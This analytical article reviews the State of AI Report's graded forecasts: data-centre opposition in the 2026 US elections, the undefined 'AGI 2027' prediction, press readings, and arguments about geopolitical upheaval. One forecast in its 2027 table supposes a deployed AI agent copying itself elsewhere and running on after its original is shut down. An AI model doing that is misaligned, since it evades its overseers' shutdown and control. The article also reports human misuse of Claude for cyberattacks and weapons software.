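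Benaich also gave a partial, worth half a point, to the forecast that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. Many attacks occurred, including one Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations and the model did 80% to 90% of the work. American officials held briefings and members of Congress wrote letters, but no emergency international debate followed. The State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* had ruled out counting a scheduled debate as a hit. Benaich based the partial on the Security Council's discussion of AI risks on 23 September 2026, but the Council had already held a high-level debate on AI in September 2025, before he made the forecast.

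The sixth forecast was that "AI neutrality" would emerge as a foreign policy doctrine among countries that could not build their own AI. It would have counted as correct if a government had formally refused to align its computing or models with either the American or the Chinese side. The report found discussion of neutral AI hubs but no such doctrine, and graded the forecast a miss.

### Data centres and the November elections

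Benaich had predicted that "datacenter NIMBYism" (from "not in my back yard") would spread rapidly across the United States and sway some of the 2026 midterm and governors' elections. When he graded the prediction in October, 26 days before the vote, opposition to data centres was a campaign issue and critics of data centres had won primaries. He marked it partly correct because the elections had not yet taken place.

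Opposition to data centres had been building for a year. In November 2025, Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia after calling on technology companies to pay their "fair share" towards the electricity grid, Fortune (2025) reported. In Georgia, two Democrats unseated Republican members of the commission that sets electricity rates. A March 2026 Gallup survey cited by Benaich found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear plant. By August the issue had crossed party lines. In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor and a close Trump ally, was running advertisements attacking his Democratic opponent for suggesting the state could become a global AI data hub, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The opposition had reshaped the midterm campaign and brought Trump to the industry's defence,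 the Associated Press reported in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026).

On 3 November, local voters in ten states decided 41 measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio towns that approved outright bans and four that banned sites using more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. Voters had mostly local reasons, including electricity costs and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*) and utility bills and pollution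 (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

These votes settle the first half of Benaich's forecast. The second half was about elections for office, and the best examples are in Ohio and Texas. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made data centres central to his campaign and defeated the sitting Republican senator, Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how the winning Democratic candidates for governor and senator in Texas had both campaigned on the issue. Gina Hinojosa had urged the outgoing governor to halt construction until the legislature could meet, and James Talarico wanted to end a sales tax exemption that may cost the state $3.3 billion.

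A candidate can campaign on an issue and win for other reasons. Texas Democrats won several statewide offices on the same night, which suggests a broader swing, and isolating the effect of data centres would require exit polls or a comparison of similar districts. However, the State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics*, published on Benaich's site, had set a less demanding standard. Under that standard, a candidate's platform, a campaign advertisement or a post-election analysis counted as evidence if it showed that an AI infrastructure project had materially shaped a race. Brown's campaign probably qualifies. If Benaich changed the grade to a hit, his overall record would rise to 49% on hits alone and 58% with half credit.

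It is less certain that the votes will stop construction. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted 7–0 against a data centre linked to Amazon, but the developers went ahead through the county and with a state utility approval. Still, the White House cannot use the order against state AI laws to override this opposition, because the order exempts state rules on data-centre permits. American companies have far more chips than Chinese ones, but they need data centres to house them.

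### How much a self-graded record can show

Benaich publishes his mistakes along with his reasons, which few commentators on AI do. Some of the grades are generous, but a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the total.

The site's notes record one exception to its rule against editing forecasts. In 2023 Benaich predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running models. The 2024 deck broadened this to "acquires or builds", and he counted it as a hit, citing reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman was raising money and that cloud companies were designing their own chips. He also counted as a hit a forecast that an AI song would enter the American top ten or Spotify's top hits, citing an earlier song and another that reached number 27 in Germany. In 2022 he and Hogarth counted as a hit a forecast that a small image model would match a record, though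 the model only "almost matched" it. Counting these three forecasts as misses would lower the strict rate from 48% to 43%.

Benaich graded the forecast about state AI laws more strictly than outsiders expected. On Manifold, a play-money betting site, a market on how he would grade it stood at 82% for "yes". One trader argued that anyone who had worded the forecast that way would probably count it as fulfilled, but Benaich gave it a partial. The title of Manifold's *SOAI#10* doesn't mention the Supreme Court, so some traders may have had an easier condition in mind.

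The site's publicity is more favourable than the grades. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists the data-centre forecast first among its successes, although it discloses that the forecast received only a partial grade.

Benaich chooses the questions he forecasts, which limits what his score can show more than any grading errors do. A good score shows that he can pick some events that will happen, but not that he has counted sovereign AI pledges correctly or that Europe should build its own models. His description of the June directive also needs its own evidence, however good his forecasting record is.

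### Nine forecasts for 2027

The 2026 edition has nine new forecasts, none of which Benaich labels geopolitics. The Korean writer Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), rated how easily an outsider could judge each one from public material:

| Forecast | Must a government act? | Lee's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Visa or Mastercard adopts a dispute rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents | No | Easy |
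| After a month of customer work, an agent fails half as often on new tasks without a new model | No | Hard |
| A US regulator or exchange blames an abnormal share-price move on matching orders from retail AI agents | Possibly | Easy |
| An AI-led cyberattack steals the complete weights of a leading lab's closed frontier model | No | Medium |
| A US state makes businesses accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents | Yes | Easy |
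| An autonomous AI team beats human-led model research on equal time and compute | No | Hard |
| A deployed agent copies itself elsewhere and keeps running after its original shuts down | No | Medium |
| American labs officially launch frontier cyberdefence products | No | Easy |
| "AGI 2027" | No | Impossible |

Only the consumer law forecast requires a government to act, and that government would be an American state. The theft of a model's weights would also matter a great deal to governments, since an order like the June directive cannot withdraw a stolen copy. But a victim might keep the theft secret, so Lee rates that forecast as only moderately easy to grade. The cyberdefence forecast may be too easy to fulfil. Anthropic was already giving selected defenders access to Mythos 5 before Benaich published, so whether the forecast counts as fulfilled may depend on what he means by an official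 launch.

Benaich writes in the launch essay that Washington is asserting control over frontier AI, but oddly, he makes no forecast about it. He could have predicted a second export order against a model, or a European law requiring hospitals to keep a fallback. Either prediction would have tested his main political claim by October 2027.

### "AGI 2027"

The final forecast reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Lee found a one-sentence explanation on the site, that AI is progressing so fast that Benaich expects AGI in 2027. As evidence of speed, the launch essay cites Anthropic's own measure that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, with people setting the tasks and supervising. Lee accepts that progress is fast but objects that nothing connects the speed to AGI.

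The forecast has no threshold, though Benaich's rules require one, and its deadline is unclear. If he grades the forecast in October 2027, as his usual schedule suggests, almost three months of the year will remain, so he would have to decide early, as he did with the midterm elections.

The forecast's grade will depend mostly on how AGI is defined. The 2024 deck's definition covers all economically valuable tasks, including plumbing and nursing, so the forecast could come true in 2027 only with a revolution in robotics as well as in software. If AGI only has to match people at most intellectual work, the forecast is much more plausible, but someone would still have to decide which work to test and which people to compare it with. Benaich could also accept a lab's announcement that it had built AGI. It would be easy to check whether a lab had announced this, but labs have commercial reasons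 to do so early.

Lee partly defends the lack of a definition. Experts disagree on what AGI is, and the date depends largely on the definition chosen, so leaving the term undefined could be honest. Lee also suggests that the line may be more a flourish for the report's tenth anniversary than a measurement. But Benaich could have acknowledged the disagreement by giving a date for each of two or three definitions. Because he gave no definition, he can decide what AGI means after seeing the result.

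Other forecasters have defined their terms. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks the same kinds of questions of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. As Lee reports, LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. In the spring of 2026, the experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI had arrived by 2100. Assuming that it does arrive, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

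The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone, an "automated coder" that can take over the coding at an AI lab. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lee attributes the change to faster growth in the length of tasks that AI can finish. The group had assumed that this length doubled every 5.5 months and now assumes 4 to 4.5 months, which raises the assumed yearly growth from about 4.5-fold to between six- and eightfold.

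Benaich's 2027 and LEAP's 2050 are 23 years apart, but they are dates for different milestones, and an automated coder could arrive years before LEAP's experts would recognise AGI. Outsiders can examine whether the other two forecasts were wrong. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that AI's coding time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace implied by the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. The paper gives both numbers, so readers can decide which comparison is fair.

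Carefully defined forecasts can still be inaccurate. LEAP's respondents expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, within days of the survey. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to suspect that 2047 and 2050 are too late, but it doesn't justify a forecast of 2027.

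Benaich could still make his forecast gradable without rewording it. His site published what would count as correct for the data-centre and state-law forecasts before he graded them. It could do the same here, using either LEAP's definition or the one from his own 2024 deck. It could also name a date in 2027 for grading the forecast and someone other than Benaich to grade it.

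## How the press read the report

In November 2026 etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service, read the report as a sign of geopolitical upheaval ahead of AGI. Benaich gives some support for the emphasis on geopolitics. In the newsletter essay that launched the report, he writes that Washington had cut off foreign customers, and the third of the year's three developments he names is that "access and control are becoming more consequential". But he never connects this to AGI. He expects AGI in 2027, but "AGI 2027" is the last of his nine forecasts, and the essay highlights three others without using the term.

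### What other readers picked out

PyTorchKR, whose readers write software, presented the report as mainly about models and agents. The title of its summary mentions the race between three labs, the agent security incident and "AGI 2027". None of the five key points at the top is about governments, and policy and geopolitics come seventh in a table of nine topics. One key point describes an experiment with GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model. Researchers changed the model's tools, context and feedback but not its weights, and its success rate on 100 programming tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5%, a finding developers can apply right away. PyTorchKR also included a slide from the full deck on South Korea's national strategy.

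Lee was interested in measurement, especially in whether anyone could judge if the forecast "AGI 2027" had come true. Lee also worried that investors, regulators and people choosing a career all take AGI forecasts into account, and that if the forecaster doesn't define AGI, each of them acts on a different idea of it. An investor who takes AGI to mean machines that can run an economy will expect far more upheaval than one who takes it to mean very good office software. Lee advised individuals to ignore the date and track how much of their own work AI finishes without needing a check.

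*The Year AI Went Industrial*, DeepLearning.AI's English-language review of the previous edition, describes politics as one of the barriers to AI's economic potential, along with capital and physics, now that technical limits matter less. In the upheaval reading, AI disrupts politics instead. Both can be true, but the first leads readers to look for permits and power lines, and the second for rivalry between states.

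Journalists also focused on several different topics in earlier editions. The reference page on the State of AI site lists past coverage, including a Belfer Center piece on whether China was beating the United States to AI supremacy and Fortune articles about OpenAI's vanishing lead and about bad data that can poison models.

Chinese-language news that week may have made the geopolitical story easier to see, since an editor who handles such stories every day could easily turn to the policy slides first. Four days after the report came out, 葉 (2026) called AI the core battlefield of global geopolitics in *AI發展的雙面刃* ("The double-edged sword of AI development"), a weekly round-up on a Taiwanese news site. Trump had warned that data centres might go to China if problems such as electricity costs held them up in America. Congress had passed a law restricting American investment in Chinese chips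 and AI, and the Treasury had issued its first fine, $200,000, to an investor who had not declared a stake in a Chinese robotics company.

These few articles are evidence of how people received the report, but not of whether Benaich is right, because their writers worked from his material. PyTorchKR and Lee both report that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from about $30 billion to $105 billion during 2026. Those figures are in the launch essay, and Lee points out that they ultimately come from the companies. Repeating the figures doesn't make them more reliable, and the same is true of claims about Washington.

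### From "AGI 2027" to upheaval

The upheaval reading has to be judged as an argument, whoever makes it. It needs three premises and a conclusion, and Benaich supplies only some of them:

| Step | Who supplies it | Closest point in the report |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | Benaich states it, without a definition | "AGI 2027" |
| Whoever controls AGI gains decisive power | Benaich at most suggests it | Governments assert control as they prepare for more capable systems |
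| States are already seizing control | Benaich states it of the United States and suggests it of others | The June directive, the Pentagon dispute and sovereign AI programmes |
| The international order will be upset | The reader | Other countries have seen that Washington can cut them off |

The first two steps may use "AGI" to mean different things. Benaich (2025), in *2025年人工智能现状报告*, a Chinese repost of the previous year's deck, acknowledged that AGI has no agreed definition. A system that matched people at most office work might be enough to fulfill the "AGI 2027" prediction. It would change many jobs, but it would not obviously change who wins a war. The second step needs a much stronger system.

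In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal argues the second step more carefully. Many leaders of frontier labs believe models will keep improving predictably as developers add data, computing power and size. If they are right, Segal writes, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years and would transform geopolitics. He adds that this "is not a given" and that other researchers are more sceptical. His claim is also about superintelligence, which would be considerably more capable than AGI.

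The third step is the best supported, at least for the United States. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, stresses that the government caused the June shutdown, not technical or business problems. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that until Congress acts, American developers can lose their flagship products with little warning. The plural "states" is harder to support, because the American government is the only one in the launch essay that restricts a frontier model, while the others are mostly buying computing capacity.

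Government control can also be explained without AGI. A year earlier, in an essay that declared AGI dead as a goal, Air Street Press wrote that "compute now clearly runs on geopolitics". It reported that the US government had taken stakes in the chipmaker Intel and the rare-earth producer MP Materials, and a cut of Nvidia's revenue from China.

Even if all three premises are true, upheaval doesn't follow. If an American lab built AGI in 2027 and the US government decided who could use it, the United States, already the most powerful country, would become more powerful, and its allies would depend on it more. Concluding that the international order would break also requires assuming that China or the allies would resist and would have the means to do so.

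### The case for taking it seriously

The reading is stronger without AGI. Fable 5 was not AGI under any definition discussed so far, but worries about its ability to exploit software flaws were enough to prompt an emergency export order and talks between Brussels and Washington. Governments act on what they think is coming, so even a mistaken belief can start an arms race. Investors are preparing too. According to Chatham House, spending on military AI and on AI with both civilian and military uses has risen sharply, and venture capital for defence technology reached a record in 2025.

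There are also good reasons not to dismiss an early date. Benaich describes benchmarks on which models nearly reached the top scores within months, although the designers had expected the tests to last for years. Todd's comparison showed that forecasters have mostly erred by expecting too little progress.

A small American lead could also become a large one without growing by a single month. Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind, so take six. What that lag is worth depends on how fast the leader is moving:

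lead, in months of progress at today's pace = lag in months × speed-up

At today's pace, the United States' six-month lead is worth six months of progress, which has not given it anything close to decisive power. If AI took over enough of the research to make progress twelve times as fast, the same lead would be worth six years of progress at today's pace. The follower might then speed up too, but only after the leader had had a much stronger system to itself for six months. Benaich highlights a forecast that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research, given equal time and compute, before October 2027. If that happens, a large speed-up will be more plausible.

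Disorder could also come from much weaker actors than the United States or China. Benaich recounts a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which a group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as a development team to write weapons guidance software. The group test-fired a guided rocket, though Anthropic says that the test appears to have failed and that it found no evidence of a working weapon. Even so, a small armed group had reached the launch stage with the help of a commercial product, and it would not have needed AGI to try again.

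### The cautions that weaken it

The twelvefold speed-up is an assumption, and it is subject to Benaich's main caution that "sustained, fully autonomous recursive improvement remains to be demonstrated". His example of what exists is autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits the code that trains a small model, runs a five-minute experiment and keeps the change if it helps. It repeats this all night on one processor, which automates a useful part of research.

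Agents still lack what Benaich calls scientific taste, which is the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, recognise a promising direction and know when to give up on a familiar approach. He thinks models may need to learn this from failures and abandoned alternatives, which researchers seldom publish. Labs have their own records of failed experiments, so the obstacle may be temporary. But until someone overcomes it, readers who expect upheaval by 2027 have to assume without proof that agents will acquire this taste, the most important step in the forecast.

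Progress is also uneven. Benaich found Claude Opus 5 a step back from Opus 4.6, and Opus 5.5 good again. He places robotics near its "GPT-2 moment". OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, in 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT made such systems widely useful. Robots may become widely useful faster than that. But much of a country's power depends on factories, ships and soldiers, and software that excels at office work would change those more slowly than it changed offices.

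Falling prices also make it harder for one country to keep an advantage. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by 47% every quarter since 2023. A task that costs $100 today would cost about $28 in six months:

$100 × 0.53 × 0.53 ≈ $28

The cheapest model at that point might still be American and subject to an export order, so the estimate doesn't show that a rival could use it. But customers can also get more out of the models they already have. The 13-point gain for GLM-5.1 is close to the 12-point gap CAISI measured between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 on software repairs. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and tasks, but it suggests that a country cut off from the best model could make up part of the loss with better tools.

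The second and third steps of the argument are also in tension. Segal notes that the labs hold most of the ability to build new models and most of the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses, and that they increasingly rival states in power and reach. He wants Washington to build strong relationships with them, and warns that politicising those relationships or overstepping would slow innovation and weaken foreign trust in American technology. If he is right, a government that seizes control clumsily gets less power from AI than it hoped. It could still accept that loss if it thought a company would otherwise hold the power.

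The two main rivals also do not talk as if a break were inevitable. According to Fudan University's *China-U.S. AI Dialogue Takes Another Step Forward*, Xi told Trump in September that the two countries compete in AI but have even greater scope for cooperation. Such remarks are easy for a president to make, and Congress passed the law on investment in China within a few weeks of them.

Chatham House leaves AGI out of its short-term analysis of the AI race. It says that experts disagree about what AGI would entail and that most increasingly regard it as hypothetical and at least several years away. Experts have often underestimated the pace of AI progress, so their view is modest evidence against a 2027 date for AGI. Chatham House's other reason for excluding AGI is the profound social and economic upheaval it might bring. etnet has a similar view of that upheaval and differs mainly on when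 AGI might arrive.
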